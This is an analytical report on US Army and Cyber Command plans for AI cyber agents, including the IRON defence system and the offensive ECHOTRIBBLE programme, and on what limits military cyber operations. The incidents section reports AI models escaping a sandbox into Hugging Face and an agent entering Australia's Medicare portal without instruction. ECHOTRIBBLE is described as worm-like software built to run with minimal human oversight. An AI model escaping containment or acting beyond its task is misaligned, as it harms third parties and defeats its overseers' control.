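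### Project Griffin

The Army began its next step early in 2026 with a war game at the Pentagon, where it asked 14 technology companies how they would respond to thousands of autonomous cyber attacks at once. Developments Today's *The Army is testing how far autonomous cyber defense should go* describes the setting as a crisis in the Indo-Pacific in 2027. AFCEA reports that officials identified about 20 possible capabilities and narrowed them to three projects, one of which is Project Griffin.

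The exercise dealt only with defending the Army's own networks, according to Axios' *Army turns to tech giants to map out AI cyber defenses* (2026). Eubank told reporters that developments he had expected in 12 to 18 months had already arrived. If AI only helps people do their jobs, he said, "we're going to be more behind than we believe." The general keeps people in the loop, but he evidently doesn't expect to do so for every task.

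Project Griffin would build a system called the Intelligent Response and Orchestration Node (IRON). It would take data from the Army's network sensors, separate real threats from false alarms, and send commands to security software the Army already uses. Lawrence reports that the commands cover seven functions, from temporary firewall blocks to patching flaws.

Administrators would set "confidence thresholds" for different levels of response. For example, they might let IRON block a suspicious address for ten minutes when its confidence in an attack is fairly high, but require near certainty before it isolates a server. A "master kill switch" would stop pending actions at the higher levels within seconds, and an "undo" function would reverse commands the agents had already sent. IRON would also have to log all its actions.

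More than 100 companies applied. In late October the Army announced that it had chosen Amazon Web Services and World Wide Technology, a technology contractor, for a pilot worth $2.6 million in total (Harper, 2026, *Army taps AWS and WWT to boost AI-enabled cybersecurity initiative*). That is a small sum for a system meant to protect an army, and the announcement covered only a prototype. Brandon Pugh, the Army's principal cyber adviser, expects the agents to respond alongside a human operator "or perhaps in the future, even autonomously".

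### Why start with defence?

The Army knows and controls its own network, and it has clear authority to act there. A unit doesn't normally need an execute order, a foreign government's consent or the CIA's agreement to block an intruder, and the block doesn't put an implant in an enemy's network at risk. Most of the approval process for attacks therefore doesn't apply.

The Army can also check what an agent reports. If the agent claims to have found a hidden account, an administrator can log in and look. To confirm the same claim on the hostile navy's fuel-scheduling server, a human operator would have to go back in through the implant, and each visit would give the navy another chance to notice the intrusion.

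But the Army does not fully know its own systems. The U.S. Army's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense* describes weaknesses caused by mismatched networks, old equipment and uneven modernisation. An agent might isolate a computer that looks forgotten but that a supply depot depends on.

An "undo" command could reconnect the depot but not recover an urgent order it had missed. An enemy who worked out IRON's thresholds could also fake attacks to make it cut off healthy machines. Wayne Sok, who manages the Army's defensive cyber products, worried that an adversary might attack the agents themselves. If they are vulnerable, he said, having many of them on the network has "just made it worse".

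Speed can even be a disadvantage in defence, because an agent that blocks an intruder at once ends any chance to learn what the intruder is after. The war game explored ways to lure and mislead enemy agents, and Pugh wants tools that "detect, divert and deceive". Defenders who want to deceive an intruder have to leave it connected for a while, so they face a smaller version of the dispute over whether to collect intelligence or attack.

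In *Remarks of Katherine Sutton* (2026), the Pentagon's cyber policy chief called for a move from "human speed to machine speed" in defence, and asked how to make autonomous defence reliable without creating new risks inside the network. *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations*, by Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues at the Army Cyber Institute at West Point, lists technical weaknesses, operators' lack of trust in agents and insufficient governance among the problems the military has to solve before it can use agents responsibly.

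### The failure commanders fear

In 2026, incidents involving OpenAI's models gave commanders real examples of what could go wrong. In one, the models escaped from a sandbox and got into Hugging Face's systems, which Sok called a "reality check".

The breach in Australia is probably closer to what commanders fear. In June an OpenAI agent got into a data portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

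Australia is one of America's closest intelligence partners. If a Cyber Command agent had done the same thing, it might have done just as little damage to computers, but American officials would have had to explain to Australia why military software was inside its health system.

Other cases in 2026 involved malicious software uploaded to RubyGems, a public code library, and an attempt to hack the US Education Department. Bot Mutiny's *Army Cyber Command Plans ECHOTRIBBLE Autonomous AI Agents to "Neutralize" Targets* (2026), which summarises an investigation by the news site The Intercept, reports that nobody had told the agents to attack anything in these cases or the two earlier ones.

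These incidents are relevant to Task Force Lexington because it also uses a sandbox before letting agents onto a real network. OpenAI's experience shows that a sandbox can fail, at least when the model inside is very good at finding flaws. The Army's agents may be less able to escape because they are weaker, but that protection would disappear if the Army adopted stronger models. The incidents do not show how often agents go astray, because the list includes only failures and gives no count of the tasks that ended normally.

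### ECHOTRIBBLE, an agent meant to attack

Army Cyber Command is also planning agents with the freedom that commanders have reason to fear. *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies* (Biddle, 2026), published by The Intercept, made the programme, ECHOTRIBBLE, widely known in October 2026. One document the command circulated to possible contractors describes agents that would "autonomously navigate infrastructures" and neutralise targets, which could mean disabling them temporarily or permanently, or deleting them. In another, which answers contractors' questions, the Army calls the work "primarily focused" on offensive missions.

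The agents would work somewhat like a computer worm, moving quietly from device to device until they found the target, then removing themselves after finishing the job. To stay hidden, they would report back to the Army as little as possible. In an example from a June presentation, the software lands on a laptop, finds other devices on the same network and makes a version of itself for each kind, including an iPad and a Windows computer.

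The Army had not yet awarded a contract for ECHOTRIBBLE when Stanciuc (2026) checked the public records for *US Army picks a bid for ECHOTRIBBLE*. Companies sent in 65 proposals, five presented theirs in early October, and the Army and its partner organisation picked one on 8 October without naming the winner. The June slides planned a prototype for about 23 November, roughly six months after the start of work. If the work still needs six months, a prototype could not arrive before April 2027. ECHOTRIBBLE is therefore evidence of what the Army wants, but not of anything it has used.

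The documents describe less human approval than Eubank does in public. According to the programme's public event page, the tool "must operate with minimal human oversight". Bot Mutiny, citing The Intercept, reports that the Army could set "predefined triggers" for what and where to attack, but that the software must also be capable of "Self-Directed Behavior", a description that fits a system with no human in the loop.

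The reporting describes no point at which a person must approve the final action. But the papers are for contractors and mainly specify what the software should be able to do. A commander would still need authority to launch the software and could require it to wait for approval before the final action. The Army did not answer The Intercept's questions about how it would prevent accidental damage.

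The design would make such a rule hard to enforce, because an agent that rarely contacts its operators cannot easily ask permission. Each copy the agent makes also gives defenders something else to find, so an agent that spreads widely could expose its techniques even if it deletes most of its copies.

Hyrum Anderson, who runs an AI security company, described another problem to The Intercept. An adversary may be working through hacked computers at an American water utility, and an agent tracing the adversary through those computers could damage the utility before reaching its target. The triggers might correctly identify the enemy's server but contain no rule about the systems in between.

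### "A little bit more dangerous"

Cyber Command's first chief AI officer, Brigadier General Reid Novotny, seemed to rule out fully autonomous agents. In Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook*, he said the command "would never unleash a human-out-of-the-loop tool" and then find it had switched something on by mistake. Axios took this to mean that the command had ruled out fully autonomous use, though it was testing different levels of human oversight. Read literally, the remark could also be a promise not to release such a tool carelessly, which would leave room for a deliberate decision to let an agent run alone.

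Novotny also wanted the military to accept more risk. He told a panel that the military's purpose was, at some scale, to be "less secure and a little bit more dangerous". He wanted systems that could switch between AI models from any company, including Chinese open-source models. The Army, as Eubank described it, was much less open to outside models.

On civilian harm, Novotny relied on existing military rules instead of new ones for AI. He said that if the command trained a model to hack an entire country, the command would know about the hospitals and schools "going in", and would then test whether the model behaved as intended. This is sensible for hospitals that planners can list beforehand, but it would not help a hospital whose systems share a machine with the navy's fuel server unless somebody had already discovered that they did.

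Novotny's assurance is hard to reconcile with the ECHOTRIBBLE papers. The Army might add an approval step before it uses the software, or it might be building an ability that Cyber Command's rules would not yet let it use. Novotny has also left the job, and Rear Admiral Ronzelle Green replaced him in September, according to *Cyber Command turns to veteran of intelligence agencies for top AI role* (Matishak, 2026).

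Cyber Command's budget requests show that it wants to do much more with AI. It requested $5 million for its "AI for Cyber Operations" project in fiscal 2026, the first year it had dedicated money for AI programmes, and $138 million in fiscal 2027. The $5 million was for pilots with the Cyber National Mission Force, DefenseScoop reports. The $138 million request covers offence, defence, intelligence and shared infrastructure, according to Breaking Defense's *CYBERCOM requests 2,660 percent increase in AI for cyber operations* (2026).

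A budget request is evidence that the command intends to use agents, but it doesn't show that it has used them. Congress can cut the request, and some of the money would pay for computers and software that must be in place before any agent can run. The percentage increase is also huge partly because the command asked for so little in the first year.

The units may be doing more with AI than the central budget suggests. A Cyber Command official told Matishak that "everyone is doing their own 'home brew' thing", with pilots scattered across the organisation. These pilots are evidence against the idea that the units resist AI in general. Because they are scattered, it is also harder for anyone, including the chief AI officer, to know how much freedom each unit gives its agents.

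### Signals intelligence, from TURBINE to Mythos

The NSA automated part of its hacking long before language models could do such work. Ryan Gallagher and Glenn Greenwald described one of its systems, TURBINE, in The Intercept in March 2014, using documents from Edward Snowden. The agency ran 100 to 150 implants in 2004 but had tens of thousands within several years, too many for operators to handle one at a time. TURBINE let operators control implants in groups, and its designers wanted it to manage millions. The agency later said that reports it had infected millions of computers were inaccurate.

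One component of TURBINE, the Expert System, selected the tools an implant needed to copy data from its machine. But TURBINE followed rules people had written, so it wasn't an AI agent in today's sense. It might have had an implant send back the navy's fuel schedule every night, but if a technician had removed the implant, TURBINE could not have worked out a new way in.

TURBINE suggests that the NSA was willing to give up step-by-step human control when it had more implants than its staff could run. The work was mostly collection, which the agency could do under standing authority, and automation did not necessarily make a well-hidden implant easier to notice. The NSA has more reason to be cautious about an AI agent that explores a network and invents its own methods, because the agent may expose access that people have spent years protecting.

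Much less is public about the NSA's work with current models. The agency set up an Artificial Intelligence Security Center in 2023. Axios reported in 2026 that the NSA was one of a few government bodies with access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The White House was still negotiating wider access. Meanwhile, a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon complicated government use of the company's latest models.

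The NSA could use its access to Mythos to look for flaws in the American systems it helps to protect, to build exploits against foreign ones, or only to test what the model can do, so access alone does not show that the agency lets the model hack anyone. The first two uses begin with the same search for flaws, and the agency can decide whether to fix or exploit a flaw after the model finds it.

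## Which obstacles do officials say actually bind?

Officials who have discussed this publicly mostly say that getting permission to act was the main limit on American cyber operations before 2018. Since then, they have blamed a shortage of skilled people more often than the approval process. Approvals still delay urgent operations, and AI could make them the main limit again because it speeds up the technical work but not the approvals.

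An obstacle binds if removing it would change what a unit does or how fast it does it. Suppose the planners of the attack on the hostile navy's fuel-scheduling server need ten days to get approval, and their operators need two months to break in. If they do both at the same time, faster approval would not stop the ships any sooner. Breaking in is the binding obstacle, and approval would become binding only if the operators could break in in less than ten days.

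To show that a slow procedure binds, an official who complains about it would also need to know that the unit had the people, tools and access to act sooner.

### From too little permission to too few people

In 2025 DefenseScoop asked a group of experts, most of them unnamed, what had limited offensive cyber operations. The military conducted very few of them before 2018, and some of the experts said the main restriction then was a lack of clear authority. They said the main restriction after 2018 was that the Army, Navy and other services did not give Cyber Command enough trained people.

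Katherine Sutton, who runs cyber policy at the Pentagon, described the same shortage in September, when she told a conference that the department receives far more requests for cyber operations than its forces can fulfil (Otto 2026, *Pentagon cyber chief*). The backlog suggests that trained teams are busy, whereas they would often be idle while waiting for permission if approvals were the tightest limit. However, some of those requests might not have been approved even if a team had been free.

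Officials told senators much the same in January 2026, according to the Senate Armed Services Committee's *To Receive Testimony on the Department's Cyber Force Generation Plan* (2026). Brigadier General Ryan Messer of the Joint Staff said the force was so small that the Pentagon had to favour some efforts over others, which could delay its response to new threats. Lieutenant General William Hartman, then Cyber Command's acting commander, said the command had few operators at the highest of its three skill levels because training and certification took too long. He added that Congress had given the command authority over training in 2017, but that the command did not control the money until 2024.

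Sutton told the same senators that the department had "not identified any specific new authorities that are necessary". The context limits how much can be inferred from this answer. The hearing was about a plan to recruit and train cyber forces, and the senator had asked what Congress could provide. Congress does not write presidential memoranda such as NSPM-13, which Sutton had wanted to re-evaluate eight months earlier.

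General Joshua Rudd now leads Cyber Command and the NSA. Before he took up the posts, the Senate Armed Services Committee asked him about buying tools and access from private companies. He replied in writing that Cyber Command had substantial authorities and that "the true challenge lies in the agility of our processes". Out of context, this could be misread as a complaint about approvals.

In April, Rudd told senators that one of the biggest challenges was attracting the right people and giving them a reason to make a career in cyber (Senate Armed Services Committee, *To Receive Testimony on the Posture of United States Special Operations Command*, 2026). The committee's chairman, Roger Wicker, said operators were working overtime and that the Pentagon was not ready to produce replacements.

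Timothy Neslony, a retiring Air Force officer, is more specific about which people are missing. He started as an operator and developer at the NSA, commanded cyber units and later directed military cyber policy at the White House. In *Cyber Operations Aren't Slow — Our Thinking Is* (Neslony, 2026), he divides the roughly 6,200 people in Cyber Command's main operational force by what they can do when a tool fails. Most can run tools built by others. Some also know particular tools and enemy networks well but cannot write new code. Only "dozens" can build a tool and change it during an operation.

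If a targeted navy server runs an unusual version of its software and the standard implant crashes on it, the operation waits until one of the few dozen best operators is free. Hiring a hundred more ordinary operators would not help. Neslony therefore wants the best operators to put their methods into AI agents that can scout a network, check that an access still works and choose a tool, so that less skilled colleagues can do more.

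Cyber Command gives a related reason for wanting AI. In budget documents that Matishak quotes, it says it needs systems to help operators respond to threats "faster than human operators alone can achieve". Cyber Command is asking for money, so it has an incentive to describe a problem that money can solve, but the request fits the complaints about people.

### Who still blames approvals?

Neslony says the way the command was organised too often limited its ability to help in emergencies, and that he has lived through many of them in 20 years. He recalls a telephone call late on a Friday afternoon. A group affiliated with al-Qaeda had seized an American aid worker and was preparing to move her within the hour, and special operations forces wanted cyber operators to find her within 30 minutes. He does not describe how the case ended.

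Neslony thinks the command inherited a force designed for patient intelligence work. But he argues that better people and tools will not make operations fast if senior officials far from the scene must approve every significant action. His model is the joint terminal attack controller, a specialist who travels with ground troops and can call in airstrikes within rules commanders set beforehand. Some strikes still need approval from a higher headquarters, and he accepts that some cyber operations would too.

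He believes the Pentagon could do this under existing authorities. If he is right, the remaining obstacle is how far down senior officers and officials choose to delegate their authority. Edwards, a Marine officer, similarly complained that units had to ask Cyber Command before striking back at an intruder.

The former military official who told DefenseScoop about agencies being closed at night and on weekends also thought the process worked for single operations but could hinder campaigns that need constant activity. Closed offices would repeatedly delay such a campaign. A night shift at the State Department might solve that without a new presidential memorandum.

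Representative Don Bacon, who chairs the House subcommittee on military cyber operations, went further in June 2025, saying he had talked to "multiple layers" of the organisation and found that its rules of engagement restricted it. He said the rules might be appropriate but wanted the Pentagon to review them. His account is second-hand, and he favours a more aggressive policy towards China and Russia, but his remarks still count against the view that the 2018 changes settled the matter.

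Thomas Wingfield, the Pentagon cyber policy official who expected oversight to shrink as the military improved, sees approvals mainly as a result of other problems. He told DefenseScoop that three problems drive most of the oversight. Planners may not know what they need to hit, may lack a weapon or access that can hit it, or may be unable to confine the damage to the target.

In the fuel-schedule case, suppose the planners could prove that the server does nothing else, that their tool works on it, and that the damage would stop there. An official would then have much less to worry about and could approve the attack quickly, or let a colonel approve it. If the planners can prove none of this, removing the official would save time without reducing the risk.

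Wingfield's explanation works well for accidents but less well for objections from intelligence agencies, which can lose a source even when an attack is perfectly aimed. Rudd called decisions about such losses one of the most critical responsibilities of the officer who leads both organisations. The senators who questioned him assumed that agencies still object to operations on these grounds, but neither they nor Rudd said how often an objection succeeds. Among senior officials, Carter made the strongest claim that intelligence agencies blocked useful work, and his evidence came from before 2018.

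Sometimes the decision-makers do not want the operation. TheBlaze, a conservative outlet, reported in *Obama's cyber chief confirms he was told to stand down* (2018) that Michael Daniel, President Obama's cyber coordinator, confirmed to a Senate committee that he was told to "stand down" in 2016 while trying to develop a response to Russian cyberattacks. He said the order came from Susan Rice, the national security adviser. A faster approval process would not have changed that decision. In 2025, Senator Angus King told Hartman more broadly that the United States had the capacity to punish its attackers but apparently lacked the will.

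Two other former commanders have talked more about adopting AI than about getting permission. At a conference in April 2026, Lieutenant General Lori Reynolds, former head of the Marine Corps' cyber command, said the military would have to "learn to trust our data". Sabin (2026) reports in *Future of Cybersecurity* that she thought AI would strain a strategy designed around a few sophisticated adversaries. General Timothy Haugh, former head of Cyber Command and the NSA, was mainly worried about poorly funded organisations that cannot defend themselves. The discussion was about AI's wider effects, and neither denied that approvals were a problem.

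### The accounts side by side

The table gives the main obstacle each person described, with the interest that might colour the account.

| Person | Post | Period observed | Obstacle named | Present interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Daniel | White House cyber coordinator | 2012 to January 2017 | An order to stop, in one case | Has argued for wide review of operations |
| Ash Carter | Defence secretary | 2015 to January 2017 | Too few useful tools; objections from intelligence agencies | Defended his own record |
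| Former military cyber official | Not public | Not public | Other agencies' offices closed at night and on weekends | Unknown |
| Thomas Wingfield | Pentagon cyber policy official | 2019 to 2021 | Poor knowledge of targets, lack of access and uncontrolled damage, which lead to oversight | Researcher at RAND |
| Edwards | Marine cyber officer | 14 years, to 2025 | Having to ask a distant headquarters | Wants more authority for units like his |
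| Don Bacon | Chair of a House subcommittee | Spoke in 2025 | Rules of engagement | Wants a more aggressive policy |
| William Hartman | Deputy, then acting commander of Cyber Command | Most of the 15 years to 2025, at its headquarters | Stopgap budgets, hiring freezes and slow training | Was seeking money and support from Congress; has since retired |
| Ryan Messer | Joint Staff general | Spoke in January 2026 | Size of the force | Supports the Pentagon's plan to rebuild it |
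| Katherine Sutton | Pentagon cyber policy chief | Since 2025 | More requests than the force can meet | Oversees that plan |
| Joshua Rudd | Head of Cyber Command and the NSA | Since early 2026 | Recruiting and keeping skilled people | Needs money for that plan |
| Neslony | Operator, unit commander, White House official | More than 20 years, to 2026 | A force designed for patient work; too few toolmakers; central approval | Promotes his own reforms |

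Most of the people who blame a lack of staff or money were asking Congress for staff or money, and most who blame approvals wanted more freedom for military units. Accounts that go against the speaker's own side therefore deserve extra weight. Wingfield oversaw policy for the Pentagon, yet he attributes much of the oversight to weaknesses in the military's own work. Neslony now describes the force in which he spent his career as badly designed.

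Rank also affects which obstacles people notice. A general responsible for more than 130 teams notices that there are too few, while a marine watching an intruder leave a network notices the order to wait. Both can be right, because different obstacles can bind on different operations. The shortage of people limits how many operations the command can run in a year, but whether it can run one tonight may depend on approval.

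None of the people in the table named fear for their careers as the main obstacle. That is weak evidence against the career argument, since few officers would tell a Senate committee that they or their colleagues had put promotion first.

The backlog of requests may also not reflect all of the delay. Neslony writes that after the campaign against Islamic State took months to start, military leaders decided that cyber was slow and began planning without it. Commanders stopped asking for help in urgent cases. Sutton's total leaves out requests that were never made, so her evidence probably understates how much harm slow approvals and slow preparation have done.

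### Did the 2018 changes make the difference?

In 2018 the government loosened the rules. If the old rules had been holding the military back, its operations should then have become more frequent or faster.

Hartman gave the best-known answer in April 2025, when he told senators that NSPM-13, the memorandum that lets the president delegate approval, "has increased our ability to execute cyber operations tenfold". He was responding to Senator Mike Rounds, who had just said he believed the memorandum was very successful and asked how successful it had been (Senate Armed Services Committee, *To Receive Testimony on United States Cyber Command*, 2025).

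Other officials support the direction of the claim. Grant Schneider, a senior cybersecurity official in the Trump White House, said in 2019 that the new process was much quicker than the old one and had produced results, according to CyberScoop's *PPD-20 successor has yielded ‘operational success,’ Federal CISO says*. He was praising his own administration's policy. John Plumb's testimony is more persuasive because he was an incoming Pentagon cyber adviser under President Biden and still credited a Trump memorandum with "important and positive contributions". The Record's *Around the horn with the head of U.S. Cyber Command* adds that he defended the new administration's right to review it. At the same hearing in 2022, General Paul Nakasone said he had made clear to senior officials what NSPM-13 had meant to his command.

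The old process was likely a real obstacle. McGhee had described operations failing to get through it before 2018, and officials from two administrations saw an improvement afterwards.

They are much weaker evidence for the size of the effect. Hartman spoke of the "ability" to execute operations, which could mean ten times as many operations, a tenth of the waiting time, or a rough judgement that everything had become much easier. He gave no starting figure, and the command has not published one. A tenfold rise would mean 40 operations a year if the command carried out four under the old rules, or 1,000 if it carried out 100. The starting figure was probably low if, as DefenseScoop reports, the military conducted very few operations before 2018, and a rise from four to 40 would be a modest change for a force of thousands.

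A rise in operations in 2018 could have come from NSPM-13 or from other changes at about the same time. Congress passed a law loosening the rules that August, and NSPM-13 came just after it, according to a letter to President Biden from King and Representative Mike Gallagher, published by WisPolitics. Nakasone also took command in 2018 and began a more active strategy of confronting adversaries abroad.

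By the time Hartman gave his figure, Congress had also given the command more control over its budget, purchasing and training. The command could hire civilians in under six months, down from more than a year. For the first time, it had met a readiness standard that requires the force to fill 80 percent of its posts and train 70 percent of its people. Hartman told the same hearing that these newer authorities and resources were helping the command do more. He said stopgap budgets, hiring freezes and a change in the military service that supports its headquarters still slowed it down. He did not list approvals, but he had just praised the approval process and was unlikely to complain about it.

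Later figures suggest that something besides the approval rules has driven growth in the command's activity. Rudd said the command carried out more than 8,000 cyber missions in 2025, 25 percent more than in 2024. Hartman had reported a rise of about 25 percent in successful operations the year before. If the two men were counting the same thing, activity grew by about 56 percent in two years without any public change to NSPM-13. More people, better tools, greater demand or a secret change in the rules could explain the growth. Rudd did not say how many of the 8,000 missions were attacks, and the command's missions also include defending military networks.

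A better test would compare how many requests the command made before and after 2018, how long each took and how many of them officials refused. It would also count how many approved operations stalled because no team or tool was ready. The government could compile these figures, but it has published none of them.

Even good figures would not settle whether the old rules were worth having, because an obstacle can constrain operations and still be useful. Critics of the 2018 changes feared that weaker review would increase the risk of escalation and put military needs above intelligence, as the Council on Foreign Relations described at the time. If officials had been stopping bad operations, a tenfold increase in operations would include some that they were right to stop.

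### Is hacking slow by nature?

Lennart Maschmeyer, a cybersecurity analyst, offers an explanation that puts less blame on any country's rules. According to Neslony, he argues that a cyber operation can do well on at most two of speed, control and intensity (how much it does to the target).

A team rushing to reach the fuel server might hit the wrong machine or cause unintended damage. Controlling the result takes time because the team has to study the network and test its tools. The more damage the team wants to do, the more it needs both careful planning and quick execution.

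There is good reason to expect such a trade-off, because hackers work inside a system whose owner is trying to keep them out and can change it at any moment. They cannot use more force, as an army can, because the system only does what its software allows. If these constraints are what make operations slow, removing every approval would help only a little, since operations would still need long preparation or would go wrong more often.

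Neslony replies that Maschmeyer has correctly described how Cyber Command operates, but he attributes the problem to how the Pentagon built the force. He denies that the trade-off between speed, control and intensity is "a law of physics". His main evidence is the few dozen people who can both operate and build tools. He writes that they can consistently deliver all three because they understand the target better than some of the engineers who designed it. In his view, the trade-off would disappear if there were many more of these people or if AI agents could use their methods.

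That is first-hand evidence, but Neslony names no operation that achieved all three and gives no success rate. The best operators may be better at every kind of work and still have to choose between speed and care. His own examples also weaken the claim. Finding a hostage's location is urgent and needs precision, but it does not require doing much to the network that reveals it. He also accepts that high-end attacks on hardened targets, such as the sabotage of Iran's nuclear centrifuges, take months or years to develop.

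Nakasone's testimony on Ukraine gives Maschmeyer some support. In 2022 senators asked him why Russia had not carried out the massive cyberattacks many expected with its invasion. He answered partly that such attacks are often "very, very difficult" to conduct. Russia's hackers did not inherit the NSA's habits or need the State Department's agreement, so American force design cannot explain their difficulties. But Nakasone also mentioned Russian assumptions about an easy victory and Ukraine's improved defences, so the case does not isolate the effect of operational difficulty.

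Recent AI results partly support each side. GPT-6.2 Astra took over the UK AI Security Institute's hardened network in about 15 hours, which showed that software can supply much of the skill that Neslony finds so scarce. But nobody was guarding that network, and the model did not have to avoid harming anyone. As Maschmeyer's argument would predict, the OpenAI models that broke out of their sandbox and into Hugging Face were fast and achieved a great deal, but OpenAI had lost control of them.

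The disagreement matters for approvals because of Wingfield's point about oversight. Officials will have less reason to examine each operation if AI agents provide both speed and control, but more reason if the agents gain speed by giving up control. In that case, the approval process may grow even as the rest of the operation gets faster.

### What happens when only approval stays slow

An obstacle that hardly matters now could become the main one if AI speeds up the other steps. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an operation takes 60 days to prepare, 10 to approve and 2 to carry out, one after another. If AI makes preparation and execution ten times faster but leaves approval unchanged, approval goes from 10 of 72 days to 10 of about 16.

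| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | 60 days | 6 days |
| Approval | 10 days | 10 days |
| Execution | 2 days | 0.2 days |
| Total | 72 days | 16.2 days |
| Approval's share of the total | 14% | 62% |

Approval takes ten days with or without AI, and nobody has become more cautious. Without AI, abolishing approval would shorten the operation from 72 days to 62, which few commanders would notice. With AI, it would shorten the operation from 16.2 days to 6.2. An officer who called approvals a minor problem in 2020 and one who calls them the main problem in 2027 could both be describing the same ten-day delay.

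In practice, approval often runs alongside preparation. If it starts on the first day, the operation without AI takes 62 days whether or not it needs approval, so approval does not bind. With AI, the team is ready after six days but waits four more for the signature, so approval now binds even though it takes no longer than before.

The result depends heavily on how much of the preparation AI can shorten. Suppose half of the 60 days is spent waiting for a clerk at the naval base to open an attachment, and AI cannot shorten that wait. Preparation then takes 33 days with AI, and the whole operation takes 43.2. Approval accounts for 23 percent of that total, and the 30-day wait for the clerk is still the biggest obstacle.

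A shortage of people can turn into a shortage of approvals when AI speeds up the work. For example, ten teams that each need 62 days of work per operation, and start the next one while they wait for permission, could complete about 59 operations a year. An office that can review 100 requests a year would keep up, and the commander would be right to say that the command needs more teams. If AI cut the work to 6.2 days, the same teams could do the work for about 590 operations, but the office could still review only 100, so adding teams would not increase the number of operations.

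Sutton's backlog would then move from the operators to the reviewers. Officials could hire more reviewers, accept that most operations will wait, or let one approval cover many operations. Only advance permission would help in a case like the kidnapped aid worker's. The rescuers had 30 minutes, so even if officials cut the wait from ten days to one, the answer would come too late.
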